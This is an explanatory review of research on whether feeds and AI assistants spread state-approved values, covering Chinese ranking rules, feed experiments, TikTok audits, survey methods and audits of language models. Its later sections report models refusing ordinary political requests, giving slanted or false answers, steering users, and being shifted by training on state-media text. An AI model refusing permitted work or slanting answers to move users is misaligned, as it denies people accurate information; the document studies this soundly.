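The ranking that added news is the most similar to a mandate. The researchers inserted posts from 95 outlets that outside experts had rated as credible and that covered a range of political views. They chose posts on topics that suited each user, and news made up as much as 15% of the feed. This ranking reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, but it had no significant effect on knowledge of the news, which it was designed to increase.

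Users may have scrolled past the added stories or already known the news. They also used social media mostly on phones, where the researchers could not change their feeds. In a more successful experiment, a ranking called the "intelligence algorithm" made participants' factual judgments more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking did, according to University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*.

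Promoting chosen content barely changed how long people used the platforms. Across the five rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The added news made users rate their experience slightly worse, by 0.068 standard deviations. A platform might therefore be able to promote approved content without losing much of its audience, at least if it matches the content to users' interests, as these researchers did. It would probably lose more of its audience if it promoted party slogans.

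Many participants dropped out, and responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 5,700 in the one before the election and 3,739 in the last. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between people who left and those who stayed, but the later results are based on far fewer people than the headline figure.

They call the effects sustainable because a platform could keep such a ranking in place indefinitely, but this doesn't establish a lasting change in values. The rankings were still running when participants answered the last survey, so nobody knows whether the effects would continue after participants returned to the ordinary feed.

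#### What users think other people believe

Ranking may change people's beliefs about what others believe, even when it doesn't change behaviour. During the 2024 election, a team led by William Brady built three feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders design their own ranking. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of the feeds for eight weeks, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). A feed ranked for engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards.

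Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. A feed that limited the influence of extreme users made these estimates more accurate. But the engagement feed did not significantly change how often people posted, liked or shared.

People who perceive a more hostile network may be partly right. In the reviews published with Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a referee noted that people who see hostile posts more often could sensibly say they are more common. The error about what others find inappropriate is better evidence that people hold mistaken beliefs about other people's views.

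This fits the start of the spiral of silence, but users did not change what they said. Eight weeks may have been too short for such a change to appear. American Bluesky users also risk little by speaking up, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave where the police may act against dissent.

### A trial on a Chinese platform

None of these experiments changed the ranking on a Chinese platform and then measured beliefs. The Bilibili study recorded recommendations but didn't survey viewers, while the experiments in China surveyed viewers without using a feed. A trial that changed a feed's ranking and surveyed its viewers would test the claim behind the mandate more directly than either.

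The first difficulty is access. Browser extensions work on websites, but people mostly watch Douyin on their phones. An extension also can't promote a video that the platform never sent. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, lists shrinking access to a platform's full pool of candidate posts among the main challenges. Researchers could start with the web versions of Weibo or Bilibili and take approved videos from other participants' feeds, a method Piccardi and colleagues used.

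With a company's cooperation, researchers could work inside the app and see its engagement predictions, which they would need to tell whether a post was promoted or just popular. But the company or its regulator could then change everyone's ranking halfway through the experiment, as Meta did, so the researchers would have to record what each participant saw, including those in the comparison group.

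#### Whose feed to change

Prior exposure would also make these experiments hard to interpret. If researchers removed promoted content from some users' feeds and their opinions stayed the same, the promotion might have had a lasting effect, as X's algorithm may have, or it might never have worked. A trial would therefore need people new to the platform, or a subject that officials have only just begun to promote. Researchers could boost approved videos for a random half of the participants, then stop the boost for some of that half and see whether the effect fades.

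The effects of a boost might persist differently on Douyin than on X. If Douyin relies more on what people watch than on whom they follow, a user's viewing history could sustain the effects, as followed accounts do on X. After someone watches a series of boosted army videos, the system may predict interest in similar videos and keep recommending them after the boost ends.

The trial would also need a group whose feed boosted something non-political, such as cooking videos. Either boost could irritate people by making their feed duller, and that irritation could affect their answers. Comparing the two boosted groups would therefore isolate the effect of the political content.

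#### How many people, and what to ask

Detecting small effects requires very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each of two equal groups. That is about 1,090 people per group for an effect of 0.12, as in the X experiment, and about 17,400 for an effect of 0.03, close to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's average.

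Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by asking the same questions before the trial. If each person's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the trial needs only 1 − 0.8², or 36%, as many people, which is about 6,300 per group for an effect of 0.03. But if only 22% of those who start also answer the last survey, the ratio of final to first surveys in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers would have to recruit about 28,000 people per group. A referee of Brady's proposal, which planned for 1,600 participants, pointed out that field studies of algorithms and attitudes typically find effects well below 0.1 standard deviations, the smallest the study could detect.

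The survey would have to measure people's private beliefs separately from their estimates of what others believe, and ask about values as well as current policies. A list experiment could show whether people were hiding their opinions, but it would need an even larger sample because the extra statements add noise. Researchers would also have to keep the answers from the authorities, both to protect participants and to limit preference falsification.

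Researchers could test for collective effects, such as people falling silent because everyone else seems to agree, by showing different trending lists in different cities. Precision would depend more on the number of cities than on the number of people, since people in the same city see the same list and talk to one another.

Chinese platforms could do much of this research themselves. Taobao and Kuaishou already measure how changes in ranking affect exposure and viewing time, so they mainly lack a survey that people feel safe answering honestly.

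## Surveys of platform users and how far to trust them

Surveying a platform's users is much cheaper than running the trial described above and doesn't require the company's cooperation. But people choose how much time to spend on an app, and in China they may also be careful about what they tell an interviewer.

The best-known survey of this kind concerns TikTok, which ByteDance built for users outside China. The 2022 provisions apply to services in mainland China, so they don't require TikTok to spread "positive energy" abroad. Critics suspect TikTok favours Beijing anyway.

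### Searching for Tibet and Tiananmen

*Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025) combined two audits with a survey. In July 2024 the researchers, posing as 16-year-olds in the United States, opened 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. They searched for "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" and "Tiananmen", aiming to collect the first 300 videos for each term. Coders then sorted the 3,435 results by the attitude each showed toward the Chinese government. The table combines the four searches.

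| Videos returned | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8% | 47% | 29% |
| Favourable | 24% | 24% | 31% |
| Neutral | 15% | 24% | 29% |
| Irrelevant | 53% | 5% | 10% |

TikTok returned far less criticism than Instagram or YouTube, but no more praise than Instagram. If TikTok was interfering, it seems to have been hiding critical videos more than promoting favourable ones. But if irrelevant videos are left out, favourable videos make up half of TikTok's results, compared with a quarter of Instagram's and a third of YouTube's.

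Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that the irrelevant videos serve to distract users. TikTok may also have run short of videos on the subject, since its results for "Tiananmen" stopped after 158, and a search that runs out of good matches is likely to return poor ones. Few real users would scroll through that many results.

The results depend heavily on the search term. Xinjiang is a region that tourists visit, while "Uyghur" is closely associated with the persecution of Uyghurs there. On Instagram, 49% of the results for "Xinjiang" were favourable to the government, compared with under 3% of those for "Uyghur". The study also didn't test any terms unrelated to China for comparison. If TikTok returned as much irrelevant material for "Kashmir", the most likely explanation would be a poor search engine.

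An earlier report, the Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023), did compare platforms, by counting posts under various hashtags. Instagram had about twice as many as TikTok on general subjects, but more than ten times as many on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The Cato Institute objected that the report counted every post since each platform began, although Instagram is seven years older and its users tend to be older too. Interest in Tibet, for example, had peaked before TikTok launched internationally. Searching all the platforms in the same month, as the 2025 study did, only partly solves this problem, because old videos stay online.

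#### Popular videos that seldom appeared

TikTok might return more praise because its users like it more. To check, Finkelstein and colleagues counted likes and comments. The average critical video on TikTok had about 114,000 likes and the average favourable one 28,000, yet the search returned three favourable videos for every critical one. The ratio of favourable to critical videos was therefore about 12 times the ratio of their average likes. The same calculation gives about 4 for Instagram and 2.5 for YouTube.

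The researchers concluded that TikTok probably suppresses criticism. It may, but the mix of videos people upload could produce the same pattern. Suppose travel companies upload 300 dull, favourable videos about Tibet and activists upload 100 popular, critical ones. A search that hid nothing would return three favourable videos for every critical one, and the critical ones would have more likes on average. To rule this out, researchers would need to know which videos were on the platform but did not appear in the search results.

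#### TikTok's reply

In August 2024, a TikTok spokesperson called a preliminary version of the research "clearly engineered to reach a false, predetermined conclusion" and said that fake accounts following a script do not reflect real users' experience, according to Radio Free Asia's *TikTok promotes pro-China bias on Tibet, Taiwan, Uyghurs*. ByteDance objected similarly to the journal version and said that the researchers should have examined real users' feeds, according to Tech.co's *As US Ban Looms, TikTok Accused of Being ‘Vehicle for Chinese Propaganda’*.

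The objection is fair for typical experience, because the audits covered only search results, not the main feed. It does less to explain the differences between platforms, since the researchers used scripted accounts on all three.

### Heavy users and kinder views

In the third part of the study, 1,214 American adults reported how long they spent each day on six platforms and rated the human rights records of ten countries from 1 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). The correlation between time on a platform and the rating of China was 0.33 for TikTok and ranged from 0.19 to 0.28 for the other five.

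Heavy TikTok users tend to be young and to use other apps. The link weakened after the researchers adjusted for time on other platforms, age, gender, ethnicity and party. People whose TikTok use was one standard deviation above average rated China's record 0.13 standard deviations higher than otherwise similar people with average use. The link for Facebook, an American platform, was nearly as strong, at 0.10. Heavier TikTok users were also more likely to call China one of the world's most desirable travel destinations, and the odds of agreeing were 16% higher for each step up in time spent on TikTok.

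The main difficulty is self-selection. As with state news, people's existing views may influence how much they use the app. Suppose half of a population of 1,000 think well of China, and TikTok changes nobody's mind. If 40% of those 500 are heavy users, compared with 20% of the other 500, then 200 of the 300 heavy users (67%) will think well of China, compared with 300 of the remaining 700 people (43%). Americans who distrust Beijing have a reason to avoid a Chinese-owned app, so some self-selection seems likely.

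Finkelstein and colleagues adjusted for age and party but not for interest in China or prior opinion of it, so those factors could explain some of the remaining gap. They acknowledge that people's opinions of China could affect their use of the platform, rather than the reverse, or that something they did not measure could affect both.

Some respondents may also rate every country generously. Respondents also rated nine other countries, including Iran and North Korea, so this is easy to check. If heavy TikTok users rated those countries more favorably too, videos about China would be a poor explanation for their ratings of China. The paper's analysis covers only the ratings of China.

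The survey also measured how much time people spent on TikTok, not what they watched. Someone who spends three hours a day on cooking videos counts as a heavy user but may never have searched for Tibet. The study therefore doesn't link the content found in the audits to the beliefs reported in the survey.

### The same question in Poland

In *Algorithm Manipulation*, Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek (2026) repeated the search audit for Polish TikTok users. Twice a week from July to October 2025, they recorded the first 20 results for six Polish search terms, using three new accounts for each term. They separated factual criticism of China from hostile or racist content, which hardly ever appeared.

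| Search term, in translation | Pro-China | Neutral | Critical | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 59% | 37% | 1% | 3% |
| Tibet | 45% | 40% | 1% | 14% |
| Human rights in China | 35% | 1% | 34% | 30% |
| Tiananmen Square massacre | 6% | 10% | 77% | 7% |
| Re-education camps in China | 1% | 0% | 10% | 89% |
| Taiwan | 0% | 93% | 5% | 2% |

The report concludes that a Polish user who searched for sensitive subjects would get "overwhelmingly pro-Chinese" content. Its figures support that only for Xinjiang and, less clearly, for Tibet. The search for re-education camps returned hardly any pro-China videos, and 94% of the few relevant results were critical.

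Wording again made a large difference. In the American study, 20% of TikTok's results for "Tiananmen" were critical, compared with 77% in the Polish audit, which added "massacre" to the search. The two audits also differed in language, year and number of results, but including "massacre" in a search already specifies the kind of video wanted.

Krzyśpiak and colleagues suggest that TikTok may have deliberately "sacrificed" the subject of Tiananmen to appear impartial. They also read the lack of propaganda about Taiwan as a possible sign of control. If both pro-China and critical results count as evidence of manipulation, no result could count against it. Comparing TikTok with another platform would have been a better test. It might also have shown whether the travel and weight-loss videos in the search for re-education camps were a deliberate distraction or appeared because there were few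 Polish videos on the subject.

The audit collected 9,593 results but may have captured far fewer different videos, because the same ones could appear on all three accounts and week after week. The researchers did not record likes or views, and did not survey users. Yet they say the American study concluded that TikTok makes its audience more pro-Chinese, a stronger claim than its survey can support.

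### A copy of TikTok

Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, avoided self-selection by building their own version of TikTok. They recruited more than 8,500 Americans to spend four minutes on it and randomly assigned what appeared in their feeds. Some saw only nature and entertainment videos. Others saw real TikTok videos from Chinese state media, or from influencers who praise China but have no declared tie to its government. The table shows the results for the four-fifths of participants who could skip videos, as on the real app.

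| Outcome | Influencers | State media |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of China, on a four-point scale | +0.21 | −0.09 |
| View of its economy | +0.23 s.d. | (0.00) |
| View of its political system | +0.15 s.d. | (0.00) |
| View of its culture | +0.13 s.d. | (−0.03 s.d.) |

The figures in parentheses could be due to chance. The published standard errors suggest that the influencers' effect on opinion of China was a little over 0.2 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.27 points on the four-point scale. That is a large effect for four minutes of scrolling. Participants who had to watch every video responded similarly, although the negative effect of state media could be due to chance in that smaller group.

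The researchers had expected state media to improve opinions too, because Mattingly and others had found in 19 countries that its videos could do so. On average, people watched 27% of each state media video, compared with 28% of each influencer video and 20% of each celebrity video, so they were not avoiding state media. But it left them more upset and less inspired or excited.

The influencers' most persuasive videos mostly showed things like electric cars and fast trains, whereas many of the least persuasive state videos attacked American policy or displayed Chinese military power. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of who made a video from the effect of its content. The state video with the most negative estimate showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a country road, but estimates for single videos are uncertain because each participant saw several.

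#### What the experiment adds to the survey

The experiment shows that some TikTok videos can improve Americans' opinion of China, which makes a causal explanation of the correlation in the American survey more plausible. It does not show that such videos produced that correlation. Incerti and colleagues found that pro-China influencers appear fairly rarely in real feeds, so many heavy users may see few of them.

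The survey and the experiment also measured different outcomes. The survey's questions were about human rights, while the influencers in the experiment mainly praised China's economy and culture. The experiment's closest measure was whether participants signed an Amnesty International petition condemning the Chinese government over the 1989 killings, and neither kind of video changed how many did. Participants answered immediately after watching, so the experiment couldn't measure how long their new opinions lasted.

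The experiment also tested the effect of adding praise, whereas the American audit mainly found that criticism was missing. To test the effect of missing criticism, researchers would need to compare a feed that includes critical videos with one from which they had removed them. The experiment suggests that if TikTok had instead been promoting state media, heavy users might have come to like China less.

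Because the two kinds of video had different effects, a mandate to boost every approved video equally could improve opinions with some and damage them with others. But the viewers were Americans watching a foreign government's media, and Chinese viewers may respond differently to their own government's.

### Surveys inside China

Surveys of Chinese users find weaker links than the TikTok survey did. *How does short video use generate political identity?* studies young people in small towns, and its significance tests imply a sample of roughly 500. Short video use had a correlation of 0.12 with both political trust and political identity, a measure of how far they identify with the political system and its values. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in either measure. Short video use was more strongly correlated with trust in the media, at 0.30.

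In the paper's model, watching short videos increases trust in the media and the government, which in turn strengthens political identity. The same correlations would appear if people who already trusted the media and the government watched more videos. A statistical model cannot show which explanation is right when all the answers come from one survey. "Short videos" also covers everything on the apps, from pensioners dancing to soldiers carrying out rescues.

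Other surveys suggest that the source matters more than the amount of use. *Using unofficial media, less trusting of Chinese polity?* (Hu and Pu, 2023) found that, in a 2015 survey of Chinese internet users, those who used more unofficial media trusted the political system less. Li surveyed university students in Guangzhou and argues that social media can promote both support for the system and a civic culture. Students who discussed public affairs more on social media also had more political knowledge and social trust. A single measure of internet use would mix these patterns together. *The impact of internet use in the digital era* (Wen, Sun and Fang, 2025), for example, relates internet use in the 2021 Chinese General Social Survey to trust in the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

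#### An app that people may have to use

Self-selection is unusual on Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app the Party launched in January 2019. The app combines official news, courses and videos with a points system and group leaderboards. Within two months it was that month's most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. Lu (2020) interviewed 28 active users and found seven motives for using it, including patriotism, learning and entertainment, but also compliance, status and help with their jobs.

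If a survey found that the app's heavy users trusted the Party more, this could be because the app persuaded them, or because many of them are party members and state employees, who may both trust the Party more and face more pressure to collect points. A useful survey would at least compare people with the same kind of job and party membership status. Even then, people who open the app to satisfy a boss may also give survey answers the boss would like.

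### Hidden opinions and list experiments

Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, names two long-standing problems for survey research there: getting representative samples and getting people to say what they really believe. List experiments try to measure the second problem, known as preference falsification. Chinese citizens report extremely high support for the regime, and Truex thinks the true level is probably lower.

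Suppose researchers randomly divide people into two groups. Each person in the first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and reports only how many are true. The second group does the same with a fourth statement added, "I support the central government". If the first group's average is 1.6 and the second's is 2.3, the difference of 0.7 means that an estimated 70% support the government. If 90% say they support it when asked directly, about 20% of the population seem to be hiding their lack of support.

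This works because random assignment should make people who enjoy cooking equally common in both groups. Nobody can tell whether a person who answers "two" supports the government.

#### What they find in China

In Chen and Yang's study of Beijing students, the list and the direct question gave nearly the same level of distrust in the central government. But Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found a large gap. More than 90% of their respondents said they supported the Party when asked directly, while estimates from the list experiments were between 50% and 70%. They consider even these estimates an upper limit, because some people may not trust the list to protect them.

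The two results need not conflict. Most of the students Chen and Yang asked were willing to say they did not completely trust the government, but it is riskier to admit to not supporting the Party at all.

#### Objections to the method

The harmless statements can add considerable noise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 70% in the example has a 95% interval of about 62% to 78%. A direct question to 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about two points, though people might not answer it truthfully.

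The list also doesn't protect people for whom none of the statements is true, because answering "zero" reveals that they don't support the government. They may say "one" to be safe, which makes support look higher than it is.

Carelessness can have the opposite effect. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, and the difference of 0.5 makes it look as though half of them support the government. If true support is 90% and a fifth of respondents answer at random, the estimate will be 82%. The eight-point shortfall would look like falsification even though nobody was hiding anything. Carelessness on that scale could explain part of the gap that Carter and colleagues found, but not most of it.

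These problems get worse when researchers compare heavy and light users of an app. A sample of 2,000 people would leave only 500 in each of the four groups, and the difference in support between heavy and light users would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Most effects found in feed experiments would be far too small to detect.

### What a correlation can show

Preference falsification can produce a correlation between platform use and stated support for approved opinions even if the feed persuades nobody. Suppose 60% of both heavy and light users privately support the government. Among the rest, half of the light users and three-quarters of the heavy users say they support it, perhaps because heavy users' feeds make support look universal. Stated support will then be 80% among light users and 90% among heavy users. The feed would have changed what people say, and perhaps what they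 think others believe, but not their private opinions.

A correlation can also be smaller than the true effect. If a mandate changes every feed, and the same message appears on television and in school, light users will receive much of it too. Comparing them with heavy users measures only the effect of extra time on the app. Support for the government could be the same in both groups even if official media had raised it by 20 points in each.

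A single survey can still provide evidence against a claim about a platform's effects. If it showed no link between TikTok use and opinions of China, it would be harder to argue that the app was strongly shifting Americans' views, though an effect could be hidden if users had started out more hostile to China than non-users. A survey can also identify groups to study in an experiment, such as people who see many videos about China without looking for them.

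Following the same people over time would be more informative. Researchers could ask for their opinions before they join an app, record what it shows them, and ask again later. If their views changed only after the videos appeared, and only on subjects the videos covered, prior opinion would be a less likely explanation. Events in the news could still change both the feed and people's minds, so random assignment would be a stronger test.

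## What governments ask of AI assistants, and how the assistants answer

An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, which is software that writes text by predicting likely next words. Someone who asks an assistant about Tibet usually gets one answer, whereas a TikTok search for Tibet returns many videos, and a user who dislikes one can scroll to the next. An assistant can also write new text for every user, so a government that wants it to spread state values doesn't need to find suitable content and rank it higher.

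Steering means shaping an assistant's answers to move users toward chosen values. Suppose a user asks why a dam failed during a flood. The assistant may decline to discuss the subject. It may slant its answer, describing the heavy rain and the soldiers' rescue work but leaving out the inspectors who had warned about the dam. Or it may try to persuade the user, for example by rebutting each of the user's doubts or by praising the army when the user has asked about something else. A rule can lead to any of these behaviors, and finding one in an audit does not show that the others are present.

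### Where an assistant's values come from

A company first trains a model on a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web. If most Chinese documents about a Party congress repeat the official report, the model will tend to describe the congress in the same terms, whether or not anyone intended that. In later training, people or other models compare possible answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The company could use this stage to teach the model to praise the army or to avoid discussing it.

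When the model is in use, the company can also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question and users normally don't see. Many assistants search the web and write from what they find, so limiting the search to state media would change the answers without changing the model. Separate software can also filter the output. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that some questions made the Chinese assistant Ernie Bot suggest a new topic, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the chat history.

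The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) lists most of these layers. The Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, warns that auditing a model's answers cannot establish which layer produced them. Asking the model doesn't help, because its explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text.

### China's rules for generative AI

In April 2023 the CAC proposed that AI-generated content "shall reflect the Socialist Core Values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. The English text is in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, from ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Read strictly, the draft would have required even a recipe to reflect these values. The final rules, which took effect that August, apply the duty to people's conduct rather than to each piece of text.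 Article 4 requires those who provide or use generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", according to ETO AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

Article 4 also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, or harms the nation's image. A company can obey those prohibitions by having its assistant refuse to produce such content. The word "uphold" is as vague as the wording of the 2022 ranking provisions, and could mean anything from silence on sensitive subjects to constant praise. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

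Article 17 requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before launch. Pan and Xu describe this as government approval, which makes it stricter than the filing of ranking algorithms. They also cite a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams auditing models focused strongly on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. Such an audit would presumably accept either a refusal or the official line, so companies have little reason to make an assistant raise politics unprompted.

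In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. By December 2026 the total had passed 1,300, with more than 5 billion registered users, according to Zhuang's essay in *Qiushi*. That is more than four per Chinese internet user, so the figure must count accounts rather than people. Zhuang also lists large models and AI agents among the technologies that have opened new channels for online communication. He calls for stronger "value guidance" in governing technology but doesn't explain what companies should do about it.

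The regulator has intervened in both data collection and content filtering. During a campaign in 2025, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set stricter rules for collecting web pages, according to a CAC report that Pan and Xu quote. Other companies improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content. These measures remove material but don't order companies to praise anything.

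#### Companions

Newer rules cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, such as virtual girlfriends. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a December 2025 draft required everything these services generate to conform to core socialist values and encouraged positive uses such as spreading culture. Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that the CAC and four other departments issued the final version on 10 April 2026 and that it took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users.

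A lonely person may trust an AI companion more than a search engine, which is a clear reason to regulate companions. That trust could also make a values requirement matter more in a companion than in a homework assistant. A companion that talks to someone every evening has many chances to bring up a subject, and has a lot of information about what that person cares about.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

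Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four Chinese and five American. They drew the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had removed from social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They usually held 100 conversations with each model, asking every question once per conversation in random order. They began testing most of the models in 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025.

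When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable". This method matched human judgment in over 90% of cases.

The Chinese models also gave some answers that were wrong or left out the main point. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet according to law to create "a clean space". The internet answer favours the government. The one about Liu hides who he was, but a model with little training text about him might produce a false biography without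 any instruction to do so.

DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan may be less accurate than its similarity to the GPT models suggests. Refusals can't have been counted as inaccurate answers, because BaiChuan refused far more than 8% of the time. If the percentages are shares of all replies, including refusals, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate, as were about 34% of DeepSeek's.

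#### Instructions or missing data

Censorship has removed a great deal from the Chinese web, so a model trained on it may lack information about a banned protest. Pan and Xu tried to separate this explanation from deliberate restriction by repeating the questions in English. They found that all the models refused somewhat less often in English, but that the language mattered much less than the model's country of origin. GPT-4o refused none of the questions even in Chinese.

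Pan and Xu also tested 30 less sensitive questions, which the Chinese models refused much less often. This fits deliberate restriction, because a model that was simply weak or cautious should refuse harmless questions too. However, Pan and Xu confirmed that these subjects were less sensitive by checking that information about them was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. Chinese developers could therefore have found training text about them more easily, so the difference in refusals is not decisive evidence of deliberate restriction.

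ChatGLM refused least often among the Chinese models and was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. But it came out of academic research, which might explain its lower refusal rate equally well, and one model can't establish a trend. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove the rules caused the refusals. Deliberate restriction is still the most likely main cause, since a shortage of data doesn't explain why the Chinese models refused so much more often than American ones in both languages.

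These figures describe particular models, and Chinese companies have released many since. Pan and Xu sent their questions directly to the models rather than through consumer apps, so they may have missed filters that ordinary users encounter. The refusals extend beyond the topic of dissidents. For example, DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao.

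### State media in the training data

A government can also influence a model that it doesn't regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central authorities, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Party's study app. They then searched for long passages shared with these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

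Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were on other sites, where people and companies had copied the text. A developer that excluded every state outlet from its training data would therefore still include most of this material.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it supplied the rest. Five commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

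#### Adding propaganda to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, a Meta model whose original training data included little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first version's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. If the training had made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

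The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by a smaller amount, so some of the shift came from Chinese text in general. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered "Is China an autocracy?" by saying that China was a democratic country. The version trained on ordinary web pages still answered that it was autocratic.

The 80% measures how often an answer became more favourable, so a model could score 100% even if every answer changed only slightly. Commercial developers also mix state media with a vast amount of other text and then train the model further, so the same articles may have less effect on their products.

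#### The same question in two languages

If state media have influenced commercial models, the influence should be strongest in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each question had been asked in, chose the answer more favourable to China's government. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the questions were unrelated to China.

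In a larger test, a language model compared the answers and favoured the Chinese-language one in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions. Waight and colleagues' companion website reports results from repeating several of the tests on newer models.

Neither language provides a neutral standard, a difficulty Lazar also raised about feeds. English writing about China may be unusually critical, and Chinese writers may favour their own country even without the Propaganda Department's influence. A comparison across 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one language, makes a purely cultural explanation less likely. In countries with less press freedom, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the national language than in English, while in the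 freest countries the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for comparison instead of English.

The results are good evidence that a model can be slanted without any order to its developer. They also make slant in Chinese models harder to interpret, since a favourable answer from DeepSeek could come from Article 4, the web pages it learned from, or both. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model it tested, using software that recognises sanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy. If the software is equally accurate on sanitised and unsanitised text, and 10% of a model's answers are sanitised, false alarms will bring the share it flags to about 17%.

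### Asking for a protest flyer

American models also decline some political requests. In March 2026 the Oversight Board asked ten models, from five American companies and DeepSeek, to write protest flyers and satirical poems about the governments and leaders of ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about the five countries that punish such criticism (China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia) and 14% of requests about the five that do not (the United States, Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Chile). *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 45% for China.

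Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that models differed greatly in which flyers they would write. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none of the five against Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five against Xi, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. Refusal therefore results from how a company builds a model, deliberately or not, rather than from the technology itself.

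The Board sent its requests from Australia, where the flyers would be legal, so the models had less reason for caution than they might with a protester in Riyadh. One model declined to criticise the King of Thailand because of Thai laws against insulting the monarchy. Many AI companies tell users not to break local laws, and a model might have learned to apply that rule far too widely. Training data, deliberate restrictions or a mixture could also explain the refusals, and the Board doesn't claim to know which.

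The Board also asked whether people should support or protest against each government. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, often citing democratic values. But they were also more likely to advise against protesting in the repressive countries, mostly because of the danger. That advice would suit a repressive government even though the models didn't express approval of it.

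None of these audits shows active persuasion. Pan and Xu asked a fixed list of questions, Waight and colleagues rated single answers, and the Board mostly asked for material that users could show to other people. To detect active persuasion, an auditor would need to discuss one subject at length, disagree with the assistant, and record whether it kept arguing or returned to the subject without being asked. A slanted answer might still change a user's mind, but a different kind of study is needed to establish that.

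### The American order against "woke AI"

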